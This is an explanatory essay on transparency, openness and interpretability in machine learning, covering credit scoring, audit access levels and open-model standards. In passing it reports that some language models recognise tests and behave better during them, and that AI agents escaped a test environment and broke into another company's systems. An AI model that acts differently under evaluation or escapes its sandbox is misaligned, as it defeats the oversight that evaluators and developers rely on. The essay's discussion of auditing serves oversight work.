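# Transparency and interpretability requirements for machine learning tools, and the skills developers need to use them

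## What do transparency, openness and interpretability mean?

A machine learning system is transparent when the people concerned with it can get and understand the information they need about it. Those people include the developers who build the system, the regulators who supervise it and the members of the public whose loans, jobs or parole depend on it. *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020) cites a count of 84 sets of ethical guidelines in which transparency was the most common principle. However, writers use the word in different ways. Some mean the publication of code and data (openness), others mean models that a person can follow (interpretability), and many treat one or both as parts of transparency. The way a model comes to behave as it does helps explain why a system can have one of these properties without another.

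### How a model gets its behaviour

A conventional program follows rules that its programmer wrote. For example, a lender could write a program that refuses loans to anyone whose debt exceeds half their income, and anyone able to read the code could find out why it refused an applicant. In machine learning, the lender instead collects records of past loans, and a training procedure derives the rule from them.

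Suppose the lender has 10,000 records, each with a borrower's income, debt and postcode and a note of whether the borrower repaid. The town has two postcodes, North and South. The developer first picks a general form for the model, for instance a weighted sum: multiply income by one number, multiply debt by another, add a number for the postcode, and convert the total into a probability of repayment. These numbers are the model's weights. At the start they are arbitrary, so the predictions are worthless. Training goes through the records, compares each prediction with what happened, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error. For this kind of model, which statisticians call logistic regression, the shift has a short formula:

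new weight = old weight − rate × (predicted − actual) × input

"Actual" is 1 for a borrower who repaid and 0 for one who did not, and the rate is a small number that the developer chooses. Take a borrower with €10,000 of debt (10, if the model counts in thousands) who had a predicted 0.9 chance of repaying and defaulted. At a rate of 0.001, the weight on debt falls by 0.001 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.009, and from then on the model rates indebted applicants slightly lower. The weight on income falls too, since this borrower had an income, and it takes other borrowers with good incomes who did repay to push it back up. After many passes through the records the weights settle. Lenders often rescale them into points, and the finished model might look like this:

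score = 300 + 5 × income − 8 × debt + postcode points

Income and debt are in thousands of euros. Being from North adds 20 points, being from South subtracts 40, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 400. An applicant from South who earns €40,000 and owes €10,000 scores 300 + 200 − 80 − 40 = 380, so the lender refuses the loan. An otherwise identical applicant from North scores 440 and gets the loan.

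The 60-point penalty for living in South came from the records and whatever had shaped them, not from a programmer's decision. Walmsley (2020) describes a real case in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*. Amazon developed a recruitment tool from many years of applicants' CVs, most of them from men. The tool came to mark down CVs that contained words relating to women, and Amazon scrapped it.

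The weighted sum is a glass-box model, meaning that a person can read its workings directly from its form. The lender could have used the same records and the same three inputs to build a different kind of model. Gradient tree boosting builds hundreds of small decision trees, fits each one to the errors left by the earlier trees, and adds up their outputs. A neural network passes the inputs through many layers of weighted sums and applies a nonlinear function to the results at each layer. Either can pick up patterns that the weighted sum misses, such as debt mattering less at high incomes, and so may predict better. But neither has a single weight for debt. The effect of another €1,000 of debt now depends on the applicant's income and postcode, and the practical way to find it is to run the model. With three inputs, a developer could run the model over a grid of cases and map the results,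 but with a hundred inputs the grid would be too large for any computer.

### One without the other

Openness is access to a system's parts and history, such as its weights, code, training data and documentation. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can work out why a model behaves as it does. Some authors distinguish it from explainability. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) uses "explainability" for justifications or approximations that people can understand, and "interpretability" for the study of a model's internal logic. Many others use the two words interchangeably.

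A system can be open without being interpretable. In 2024 Meta published the 405 billion weights of its language model Llama 3.1 405B, and anyone with enough storage can download them. Reading them at one per second would take almost 13,000 years, and the reader would understand little more at the end, because no single weight has a role like that of −8 in the loan formula. Researchers have tools that recover some of the model's structure, which is not apparent from the weights alone.

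The opposite case, a readable rule that its owner keeps secret, was for years the norm in German credit scoring. SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency, says it uses logistic regression and gradient tree boosting. A logistic regression is a weighted sum like the loan formula, longer but no harder to understand in principle. Yet as Blasek (2025) points out in a set of lecture slides, SCHUFA named the method without disclosing which information went into the calculation or how much each item counted. It could do so because Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled in 2014 that scoring formulas and their weightings were trade secrets. A 2025 judgment of the Bayreuth regional court, published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), describes a credit agency that still withheld both the inputs and their weights, even from people who invoked their right to information under EU data protection law.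 Those people could learn only in general terms that defaults, insolvencies and frequent moves lower the score.

An audit is a systematic check of a system against stated claims, standards or expectations. Openness and interpretability can help auditors, but how much access they need depends on the check, and ranges from queries alone to the weights and development records. Sometimes very little access is enough. COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and its maker treats the calculation as a trade secret. Walmsley recounts how, in 2016, the journalist Julia Angwin and colleagues nonetheless compared its scores with later offending. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk.

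### Burrell's three kinds of opacity

Opacity is the lack of transparency, and Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* traced it to three sources. The first is secrecy, where a company or state hides how a system works to protect an advantage or to stop people from gaming the system. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people lack the specialist skill of reading code and models. The third is the scale and character of machine learning itself. Training adjusts a great many weights at once to fit a great many cases, and nothing in that process steers the result towards the kinds of reasons people give one another.

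These three problems call for different remedies. Openness deals with secrecy, as when the lender publishes the loan formula. Publishing it doesn't help an applicant who cannot read a formula, who must either learn how or find an adviser who can. If the lender had used boosted trees with a hundred inputs, even a skilled adviser with access to every file could not say in general how debt affects a score. Only interpretability would help then, through either a simpler model or a method that explains the complex one.

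Whether a model is interpretable depends partly on the reader's skill. PyKale's *System transparency*, a page from a machine learning course, starts with a one-line credit score, y = 200 + 0.5x, where x is weekly income in pounds. A reader can see which input counts, how it becomes a score, and what income a given score requires (£800 a week for a score of 600). As models grow more complex, answering these questions takes more mathematics, so a model that a statistician can interpret may be opaque to a loan officer. Some models are too complex for even the statistician to interpret, and beyond some point more training stops helping.

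Larsson and Heintz draw on Burrell's list and add two items it lacks: the obscure origins of the personal data that companies trade, and the way personalised outcomes hide patterns from a regulator who sees only a few of them.

The common view, stated precisely, is that openness and interpretability are each necessary for transparency, but neither is sufficient. Writers often assume some part of this without argument. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025), for instance, names interpretability and explainability as the two critical components of transparency. The claim that neither is sufficient seems right. Llama is opaque even though its weights are open, and SCHUFA's regression was opaque to the people it scored even though it was simple in form. The claim that both are necessary is more doubtful, because outsiders learned something important about COMPAS without seeing its calculation.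 Whether what they learned amounts to transparency depends on what they needed to know.

### Transparent to whom, and about what?

Walmsley distinguishes two kinds of transparency. Outward transparency concerns a system's relations with the people around it: why its makers built it and what they gain, whether they describe its abilities honestly, and whether users know they are dealing with a machine. A lender can provide all of this by being honest, whatever model it uses. Functional transparency concerns the system's inner workings. Walmsley divides it into "type" transparency, which explains how the system weighs its inputs in general, and "token" transparency, which explains one particular output.

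The refused applicant from South wants the second of these accounts, that the application fell 20 points short and lost 40 points because of the postcode. A regulator wants the general account, and may also ask whether a lender should use postcodes at all, which is Walmsley's own example of an ethical question at the general level. With the weighted sum, the particular account follows from the general one and the applicant's data. But with a complex model, a developer might be able to show that one applicant's debts were high enough to cause the refusal without having a complete account of how the model treats debt.

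Walmsley thinks functional transparency is often difficult or impossible in machine learning, and tentatively suggests the right to contest a decision as a substitute. A person can show that a refusal was wrong without knowing how the model arrived at it. But an applicant who doesn't know that postcode affects the decision is unlikely to contest the refusal on that ground.

Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, define a system as transparent to a role, such as applicant or auditor, to the degree that its structure can settle the questions that people in that role may legitimately ask. They applied this definition to a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. A candidate asks why they were rejected, a recruiter asks how the scores were produced, and an auditor asks whether all candidates are treated equally. A system's structure may settle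 one of these questions and not the others. The candidate's question is about the whole hiring process, and the model is only one part of it.

Brännström and colleagues deliberately leave out whether the person understands the answer, reasoning that an answer has to exist before anyone can explain it well. PyKale's *Machine learning transparency* likewise requires only access to relevant information. Access alone is too little for the ordinary sense of "transparency", and *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, also expects organisations to check whether the information they give users produces adequate understanding. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) adds that the information should make some action possible. This is a good aim, but it seems separate from understanding, since a person can fully understand a refusal and still be unable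 to do anything about it.

Transparency in practice also seems to serve some audiences better than others. Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build products with it and 56 policymakers. Of the builders, 53% said that current transparency practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 49% of the policymakers and 28% of the users. The researchers recruited partly through an online panel and partly through their own contacts, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap between builders and users is wide.

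SCHUFA's new credit score shows why it matters what a system is transparent about. The agency introduced the score in March 2026 and describes it as the world's first completely transparent one for credit checks. It runs from 100 to 999 and adds up points for twelve criteria, whereas the old system used about a hundred. SCHUFA says people can work out their own score without any statistical expertise. By the definitions above, the score is both open and interpretable. However, the federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2026), collected complaints from people whose rating had dropped although their finances had not changed, and one of them called the drop neither transparent nor justified. That person could presumably have looked up the points and added them, but would not have learned from this why SCHUFA gives a criterion the points it does, or why they were rated worse under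 the new score than under the old one.

The courts are still deciding how much explanation SCHUFA owes people. In October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice sent four cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). The EU's highest court has rejected a right of access to a complex formula because a consumer could not follow it. The SAFE Finance Blog questions whether this helps consumers, and the doubt is fair because consumers can show the formula to someone who understands it.

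ntv's *Bericht* (2026) reported in September that, besides the new score, SCHUFA uses others that consumers do not see. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) summarises the investigation behind that story, by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, and mentions a separate score for mortgages. A consumer who has checked every point of the published score may therefore still be assessed for a mortgage using a score they have never seen.

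## Why would transparency need openness?

Suppose the lender says that its model treats applicants from North and South alike, or that the penalty for living in South reflects how people there repaid their loans. Applicants may want to check this before believing it. The usual argument for openness starts from that wish:

1. Outsiders cannot check a claim about a system without evidence.
2. The evidence lies in the model and in the record of how its developers made it.
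3. So whoever holds the model and the record must give outsiders access to them.

Checking a machine learning tool requires evidence, and *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) notes that the evidence available to an audit depends on the auditor's access. An applicant could rely on a certifier's judgment instead, but the certifier would then need the evidence.

The developer holds only part of the evidence. The journalists who examined COMPAS did not see its calculation. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that may not emerge in controlled tests. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that people can always understand a system through its design goals and outcomes, even if its mechanism is hard to follow. The outcomes may be public, but the developer usually holds the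 design documents and test results, if they exist at all. Kroll calls poorly documented development "remarkably common", and openness adds little when there are no records to disclose.

In the lender's case, an outsider can refute the claim that the model treats both districts alike by testing it on two invented applicants who differ only in postcode, but can't test the claim about past repayment, because only the lender has the 10,000 loan records.

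A lender can hold evidence without being obliged to share it, so the argument also needs the premise that outsiders' interest in checking the evidence outweighs the holder's reasons for secrecy. "Outsiders" could mean the whole public or a single inspector. Most of the disagreement about openness concerns these two points.

### Four kinds of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box access.

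With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and see the outputs. Say the lender's system returns only "approved" or "refused". The auditor submits the two €40,000 earners from North and South, and the system refuses only the one from South. The auditor then varies the income, keeping the debt at €10,000, and finds that the system approves people from North who earn at least €32,000 and people from South who earn at least €44,000. At this level of debt, living in South has the same effect as earning €12,000 less. To know whether this also holds for people with larger debts, the auditor must test them or already know that the model is a weighted sum.

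Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next words. For the lender, this would be the score behind each decision. If the auditor knows the model's form, four queries are now enough to reproduce every score: one for a starting applicant, one with €1,000 more income (5 points higher), one with €1,000 more debt (8 points lower) and one with the other postcode (a 60-point difference). With boosted trees, the same four queries would show only how the model scores that applicant and perhaps a few similar ones.

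White-box access lets the auditor inspect and alter the full system, including its weights and internal activity. With the weighted sum, the auditor can read the −40 and set it to zero to see which refusals turn into approvals. A neural network has no such number to read, but the auditor can use its weights to calculate gradients, which measure how far the output would move if each input changed slightly, and follow them towards inputs that make the model fail. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further, to find out whether an ability the developers tried to remove is still there. But the auditor cannot tell from the weights alone where they came from, including whether the −40 reflects a real pattern of defaults or a clerical error.

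Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results. The loan records might show that only 150 of the 10,000 borrowers lived in South, and that most of those borrowed in the year a local factory closed. An internal test might show that a version without postcodes predicted repayment almost as well. Either finding would bear on whether the penalty is justified, which querying the model could not settle. But these materials alone don't let an auditor run the model the lender now uses.

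These labels have no standard definitions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator's access to a system's logs and prompts but none of the model's internals, which is what a company that builds on another firm's model usually has. A contract that promises an auditor grey-box access should therefore list what that includes.

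Outsiders usually get the least access to models and little time to use it. Brundage and colleagues write that third parties who examine the most advanced models often have only black-box access, and that even this is at the developer's discretion. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), two outside evaluators had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

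### Why queries alone can mislead

Queries alone can answer some questions about a model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that a gap in average predictions between two groups is a property of the model's outputs. In their simulated audits, extra queries improved the estimate of this gap more than access to the model's internals did.

Rare failures are harder to find by querying a model. If a boosted-tree version of the loan model wrongly refused one applicant in 10,000, an auditor who tried 1,000 random applications would have about a 90% chance of missing the error. Casper and colleagues stress that a finite number of queries can prove that a failure exists but cannot, without further assumptions, prove that there are no failures.

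Queries also don't show which part of a system produced a decision. The lender might run a fraud filter before the scoring model, and an auditor who sees only "refused" cannot tell which of the two caused the refusal. If the filter is faulty, retraining the scoring model would not fix the problem.

Casper and colleagues add that black-box methods often fail to identify causes reliably. Comparing two applicants who differ only in postcode does show how postcode affected the model's output in their case, but not why the model learned to treat postcode that way. When a model has a hundred related inputs, changing one and holding the rest fixed may also produce an applicant unlike any real person, and the model's response to that applicant may be a poor guide to how it treats real ones.

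Finally, the answers may be unreliable. A developer who knows the test questions can adjust the system to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. The developer could also return the model's answer to a different input, and someone who sees only "approved" could not detect the swap. Goyal and colleagues found that access to internals helped most with this problem. Some language models can also make test results unreliable without the developer interfering. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that recent models sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it, and calls for access to their internal activity. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from more access, but developers have reported the same behaviour in their own models.

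White-box access doesn't guarantee an answer either. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, and that methods for interpreting a model's internals are still imperfect. They argue that deeper access lets auditors try more things, which seems right, but this is a weaker claim than saying every audit needs that access.

### The case for secrecy

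Companies most often object that openness would expose their trade secrets. A published formula is easy to copy, and published weights save a rival the cost of training. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can examine a model without keeping a copy, and that other industries already protect sensitive information during outside inspections. Financial auditors sign confidentiality clauses, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. Charnock and colleagues see some risk from auditors too, because an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally pass know-how between them.

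Confidentiality addresses leaks to rivals, but it doesn't settle what the public may learn. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites a person familiar with past audits, who said that what AI companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information relevant to a model's risks. The overlap is complete in the loan example, where the 60-point gap between the postcodes is part of the secret formula and is also what applicants from South want to know about. Someone has to decide whether secrecy or disclosure takes priority. SCHUFA's decision to publish its new score suggests that a credit agency can disclose such a formula and stay in business, although SCHUFA keeps other scores hidden from consumers.

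Privacy is a stronger reason to keep training data secret. The 10,000 loan records describe real people's incomes, debts and defaults, and in a small town a neighbour could recognise some of them even without names. Releasing only the model doesn't always protect these people, since researchers have extracted training data from language models through ordinary queries. An auditor could still read the records under a duty of confidence, as the lender's own staff do, because the privacy objection is only to publication.

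Security concerns arise mainly with powerful general-purpose models. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, and that users can remove a model's safeguards with a little further training. Licence terms offer weak protection. Meta's prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models. As of July 2025, Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of such models, but they warn against treating this as evidence of safety, because models keep getting more capable. These concerns hardly apply to a loan formula. They also apply much less when only a few auditors have access, though a dishonest auditor could still misuse a version of the model without safeguards.

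Publishing a formula can also help people game it. If the lender publishes its formula, the refused applicant from South could borrow a cousin's address in North and gain 60 points. The applicant could also repay €2,500 of debt, gain 20 points and reach the required 400. The lender should welcome the repayment, which makes the applicant a better risk. Kroll gives the example of a credit model that judges borrowers by their clothes. Good clothes may go with a good income, but buying a suit doesn't make anyone creditworthy, so a careful developer would reject such a model whether or not its workings were public. A rule that people can easily game is therefore often a poor rule to begin with. However, a bank's fraud checks may be sound and still stop working once fraudsters know what triggers them.

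### What the compromises give up

Together, these objections make a stronger case against publishing everything than against letting someone inspect the evidence. Most compromises therefore limit who sees the evidence or how much of it they see.

Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which developers open a model only as far as a risk assessment shows to be safe. The drawback is that the most capable models would probably be the least open, even though outsiders may have the most reason to examine them.

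Auditors could also work through a controlled interface that runs their tests on the model but doesn't let them copy the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. Such an interface is difficult to design because outputs that look harmless individually can together reveal the secret, as they did with the four loan queries. In a variant, auditors write their tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit the tests to run on the real ones. This protects borrowers' privacy, but an auditor who never sees the real records is unlikely to come across the factory closure.

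Cryptography may eventually help. With a zero-knowledge proof, the lender could prove a statement about its model, such as that postcode plays no part in it, and reveal nothing else. Charnock and colleagues think these tools probably need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for large models. Even then, a proof would establish only the specific statement that someone had thought to check.

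In 2026, the option AI companies and evaluators discussed most was supervised access for vetted auditors, often on the company's premises. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the depth of access to the stakes. A minor update might need only queries and basic information, while a model with a large jump in abilities might need full white-box access and comprehensive documentation. EU guidance calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means.

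Supervision can be very restrictive. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues recount that in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Such an investigation may still uncover a good deal, but readers of the report cannot tell what the researchers would have found by asking other questions.

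In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and other specialists signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about auditors who work inside AI companies. It asks that these auditors have the same access as a company's highly privileged staff and full editorial control, with redactions allowed only for a limited time and for specific reasons such as privacy or security. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly endorsed editorial independence that month or soon after. Yet according to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), both companies sought strict control over publication until at least 5 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it removes secret details but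 doesn't approve whole reports, and that evaluators may say when the cuts are large.

Formal editorial control may not be enough to make an evaluator independent. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that an evaluator who hopes for another invitation, or a job, has a reason to go easy on the company, and that the Forum's independence standard cannot remove it. This incentive isn't evidence that any particular evaluation was biased, but it exists wherever a company chooses its own auditors. An auditor who needs only public material is free of it.

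Supervised access therefore makes a system transparent to the auditor first. Everyone else learns only what the auditor is allowed to publish and has to trust the auditor about the rest. This could still serve a refused applicant well, since a competent auditor will learn more from the loan records than most applicants would. The open letter treats embedded evaluation as an addition to public transparency, not a replacement for it.

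### Seeing a system and knowing it

Even complete openness may achieve less than its supporters expect. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford challenge the assumption that seeing a system is enough to understand and govern it, and they set out ten limits of transparency as an ideal. One is that disclosure can hide things, as when an organisation answers a request for records with hundreds of reams of paper. Another is that access doesn't ensure understanding. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers could not say precisely where the fault lay, although they had access to the whole system. Systems also change, so published code and data describe only the version that existed at the time.

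Ananny and Crawford would rather examine the people, institutions and practices around a system's code than the code itself. At the lender, that would mean asking whether loan officers overrule the model, for whom they do so, and where refused applicants go next, none of which can be learned from the −40.

This is a convincing argument that openness is not enough. It is a much weaker argument that outsiders can do without openness, and Ananny and Crawford acknowledge that holding a system accountable may require access to its code. Their own approach would require more access than reading the formula does, because outsiders would also need the lender's files on overruled decisions.

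It is harder to answer their warning that exposure achieves little when nobody has the power to act on it, and may make people cynical. An auditor could read the −40, trace it to 150 old loans and publish the finding. But if no regulator can order a change and the town has no other lender, an applicant from South will still need €12,000 more income than one from North.

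## Are models described as open also transparent?

Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and often call them "open source". How much outsiders can learn from a published model depends on which parts the developer released. Many developers release the weights but say little about the training data.

### What a developer can release

Suppose the lender publishes its loan model. The weights alone would be a list of numbers (5, −8, 20 and −40), which nobody could use without knowing the architecture, the form of the calculation they belong to. For a language model, users also need inference code, the program that feeds text through the weights and returns an answer. A developer can run the model with these three parts, while other parts show how it was made and tested.

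| Part | What a developer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Architecture | See the model's form and train a new model of the same design |
| Weights | Run the model, fine-tune it and examine its internal activity |
| Training code | See how training set the weights, and repeat the procedure on other data |
| Training data | Look for errors and gaps, and retrain with some of the data removed |
| Description of the data | Learn what the original developer recorded about the data, and collect similar data |
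| Evaluation code and data | Repeat the original developer's tests and add new ones |
| Documentation | Read about intended uses, known limits and test results, without being able to confirm them |
| Intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) | Find out when in training a behaviour appeared |

The lender's model weights contain the penalty for living in South, and the training code shows that a fitting procedure produced it. Only the loan records, or a good description of them, show how few borrowers lived there.

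### Two standards for open models

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, published its Open Source AI Definition 1.0 in October 2024. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. The developer must supply what people need in order to do so:

- the weights and other settings
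- the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data
- "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system"

The description must cover all the training data, including any that the developer cannot share, and explain where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. It must also list where to get any data that is public or for sale. The same requirements apply to a developer who claims to offer only "open source weights", so publishing the weights alone doesn't qualify.

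The Initiative treats a system as either open source or not. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 components of a release and sorts models into three classes by how many they include. A Class III model comes with its architecture, final weights, test results and a technical report, plus short descriptions of the model (a model card) and its training data (a data card). Users can run and modify such a model but cannot confirm everything its developer says about it. Class II adds the code for training, running and testing the model, along with the test data, so users can repeat the developer's tests. Class I adds the training data, the code that prepared it, a detailed research paper and intermediate checkpoints. The Open Source AI Definition falls between Classes II and I, since it requires the code that prepared the data but not always the data.

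Both standards also require licences that don't restrict use, which has less to do with transparency. White and colleagues count BLOOM, a language model built by more than 1,000 volunteers and researchers, as only "source-available" because its licence forbids some uses. Yet when volunteers tested the Open Source AI Definition on existing models, they concluded that BLOOM would probably pass if its legal terms changed. An auditor could still learn more from BLOOM than from a freely licensed model that came with no account of its data.

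### Must the training data be public?

The most disputed part of the definition lets developers describe some of their data instead of releasing it. FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025) lists first the objection that the definition doesn't require open training data, and reports that two prominent critics, Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens, were still unconvinced a year later. Perens wrote the original definition of open-source software. According to Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion*, critics think that withholding data makes models harder to reproduce, less transparent and less secure.

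The disagreement is partly about whether training data is like source code. The argument for the comparison is that a model's weights are derived from its training data, as a finished program is from its code. The Open Source Initiative replies in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a page of questions and answers, that people who modify a trained model don't necessarily need the original data, because they can fine-tune the model on their own data. Volunteer groups that helped draft the definition judged the code for training and data processing more important than the data for modifying a system.

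The Initiative also has legal arguments against requiring developers to publish all their training data. Patients may agree to let a developer train on their records without agreeing to have them published, and EU copyright law lets developers train on some protected works that they may not redistribute. If every dataset had to be public, the Initiative expects that open-source AI would shrink to a tiny niche. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* adds that developers who publish their datasets expose any questionable material in them, while companies that probably trained on the same material keep quiet and are harder to challenge.

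These are good reasons not to demand publication in every case, but they don't show that a description is as informative as the data, and the Initiative doesn't claim that it is. Its page says that shareable data gives users the best way to study a system, and that the definition makes full transparency possible without requiring it. The page also says that developers must share any data they legally can. The definition's text is less strict, since a list of sources is enough.

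A good description of the loan records would give the number of borrowers from each postcode, but it would include the factory closure only if the lender already knew the closure mattered.

Being able to build an equivalent system does not fully solve this problem either. The Initiative suggests that a hospital could use a description of another hospital's data to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. A second lender could do the same with its own customers and get a useful model, but a refused applicant could not learn from that model whether the first lender's penalty came from a real pattern of defaults.

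The definition may still change. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) describes a series of meetings about the definition's future, which began two years after the definition was released.

### Open-washing and complete releases

Critics call it "open-washing" when a developer markets a model as open but withholds parts that people need to examine or reuse it. Developers may do this partly because the EU's AI Act exempts open-source AI from some of its rules. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, give the example of Meta's Llama 2. Meta released the model's weights and architecture, but neither the Open Source Initiative nor the EU recognises it as open source. They contrast it with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that reached Class III of the Model Openness Framework in January 2025. Its developers published the weights and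 training methods but not the data.

*Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) points out that a charge of misusing the word "open" is hard to prove while people disagree about what it means. The charge seems fair against a company that advertises "open source" and then restricts who may use the model. But a company that promises "open weights" and publishes them has done what it said, even if it discloses nothing else.

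The September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Initiative's definition requires. Mozilla makes the open-source browser Firefox and promotes open AI, so it has an interest in presenting these models favourably, which makes an unfavourable finding more believable. It is not entirely clear how strictly Mozilla applied the definition, because the note beside the finding lists the ten criteria of the older definition for software, none of which concerns training data.

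These incomplete releases are heavily used. Mozilla reports that open-weight models made up eight of the ten most used in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

Some developers do release their models in full. The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, publishes the weights, code and training data of its OLMo language models. The volunteers who checked models against the Initiative's definition passed OLMo, Pythia, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5, and failed Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral. Mozilla also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released a national model with its weights, data and training code, so Mozilla's finding about sixteen notable releases doesn't hold for every open model.

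Public data lets outsiders check claims they would otherwise have to trust. For example, a model may score well on an exam because it was trained on the questions. Researchers can search OLMo's training data for those questions, but when a developer releases only a model's weights, they can at most look for signs of memorisation. Even with a complete release, most researchers lack the computing power to retrain a large model, and having the data does not make its billions of weights easier to interpret.

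### How much do open developers disclose?

In 2023, researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models. These are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each covering whether a company discloses a particular piece of information. Of these, 34 concern the resources that went into the model, such as data, labour and energy, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects. Publishing the weights directly satisfies only one of the 100. Releasing code that lets others train and run the model satisfies another, and describing the data well enough for others to replicate it satisfies a third.

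The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices. Seven of the 13 companies they scored did so. For the other six, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Anthropic, the researchers gathered public information themselves. They used an AI agent to find material they might have missed, and manually reviewed everything it retrieved.

The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the indicators and the companies both changed. The 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says that it also made several of them harder to meet. Four newcomers scored between 14 and 32, and without them the 2025 average would have been about 49. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. Some information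 disclosed in 2024 was missing in 2025. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training.

Comparisons between companies within the 2025 edition are safer, since all were scored on the same indicators. The five developers with open weights scored higher on average than the eight with closed weights, but their scores split into two groups. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, and IBM's 95 was the highest score in the index's history. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far more influential, averaged 30.

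The published figures imply an average of about 35 for the eight closed developers, or about 29 without Writer, which sells AI to businesses and scored in the low seventies. So DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which let anyone download their models, disclosed about as much overall as most of the closed developers and less than half as much as Writer.

A company's transparency may depend more on who its customers are than on whether it releases its model weights. IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer all sell mainly to other businesses, which may need documentation before they can use a product. The index covers only 13 companies, too few to separate this effect from others. Effort also affects the scores, because companies that prepared their own reports did considerably better. Not preparing one may have lowered DeepSeek's and Alibaba's scores somewhat, but it doesn't explain Meta's low score, since Meta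 submitted a report.

The index also measures what companies disclose, not whether people understand it, so a company could earn a high score with documents that few of its customers could follow.

No newer edition had appeared by early December 2026. Wan and colleagues published a journal version in 2026 that covers the same results.

### What released weights are good for

Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets the white-box access that companies otherwise grant to a few auditors. An auditor with a copy can test the model without the developer seeing the questions or tampering with the answers, and doesn't need the company's cooperation after the release.

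A model's weights don't include its provenance, the record of where its data, code and settings came from and how they changed, so an auditor who finds a bias may be unable to trace its source. The weights also don't show how a particular business uses the model. If a lender fine-tuned Llama to assess written loan applications and put a fraud filter in front of it, an applicant could download Meta's original model and still know very little about the system that refused the loan.

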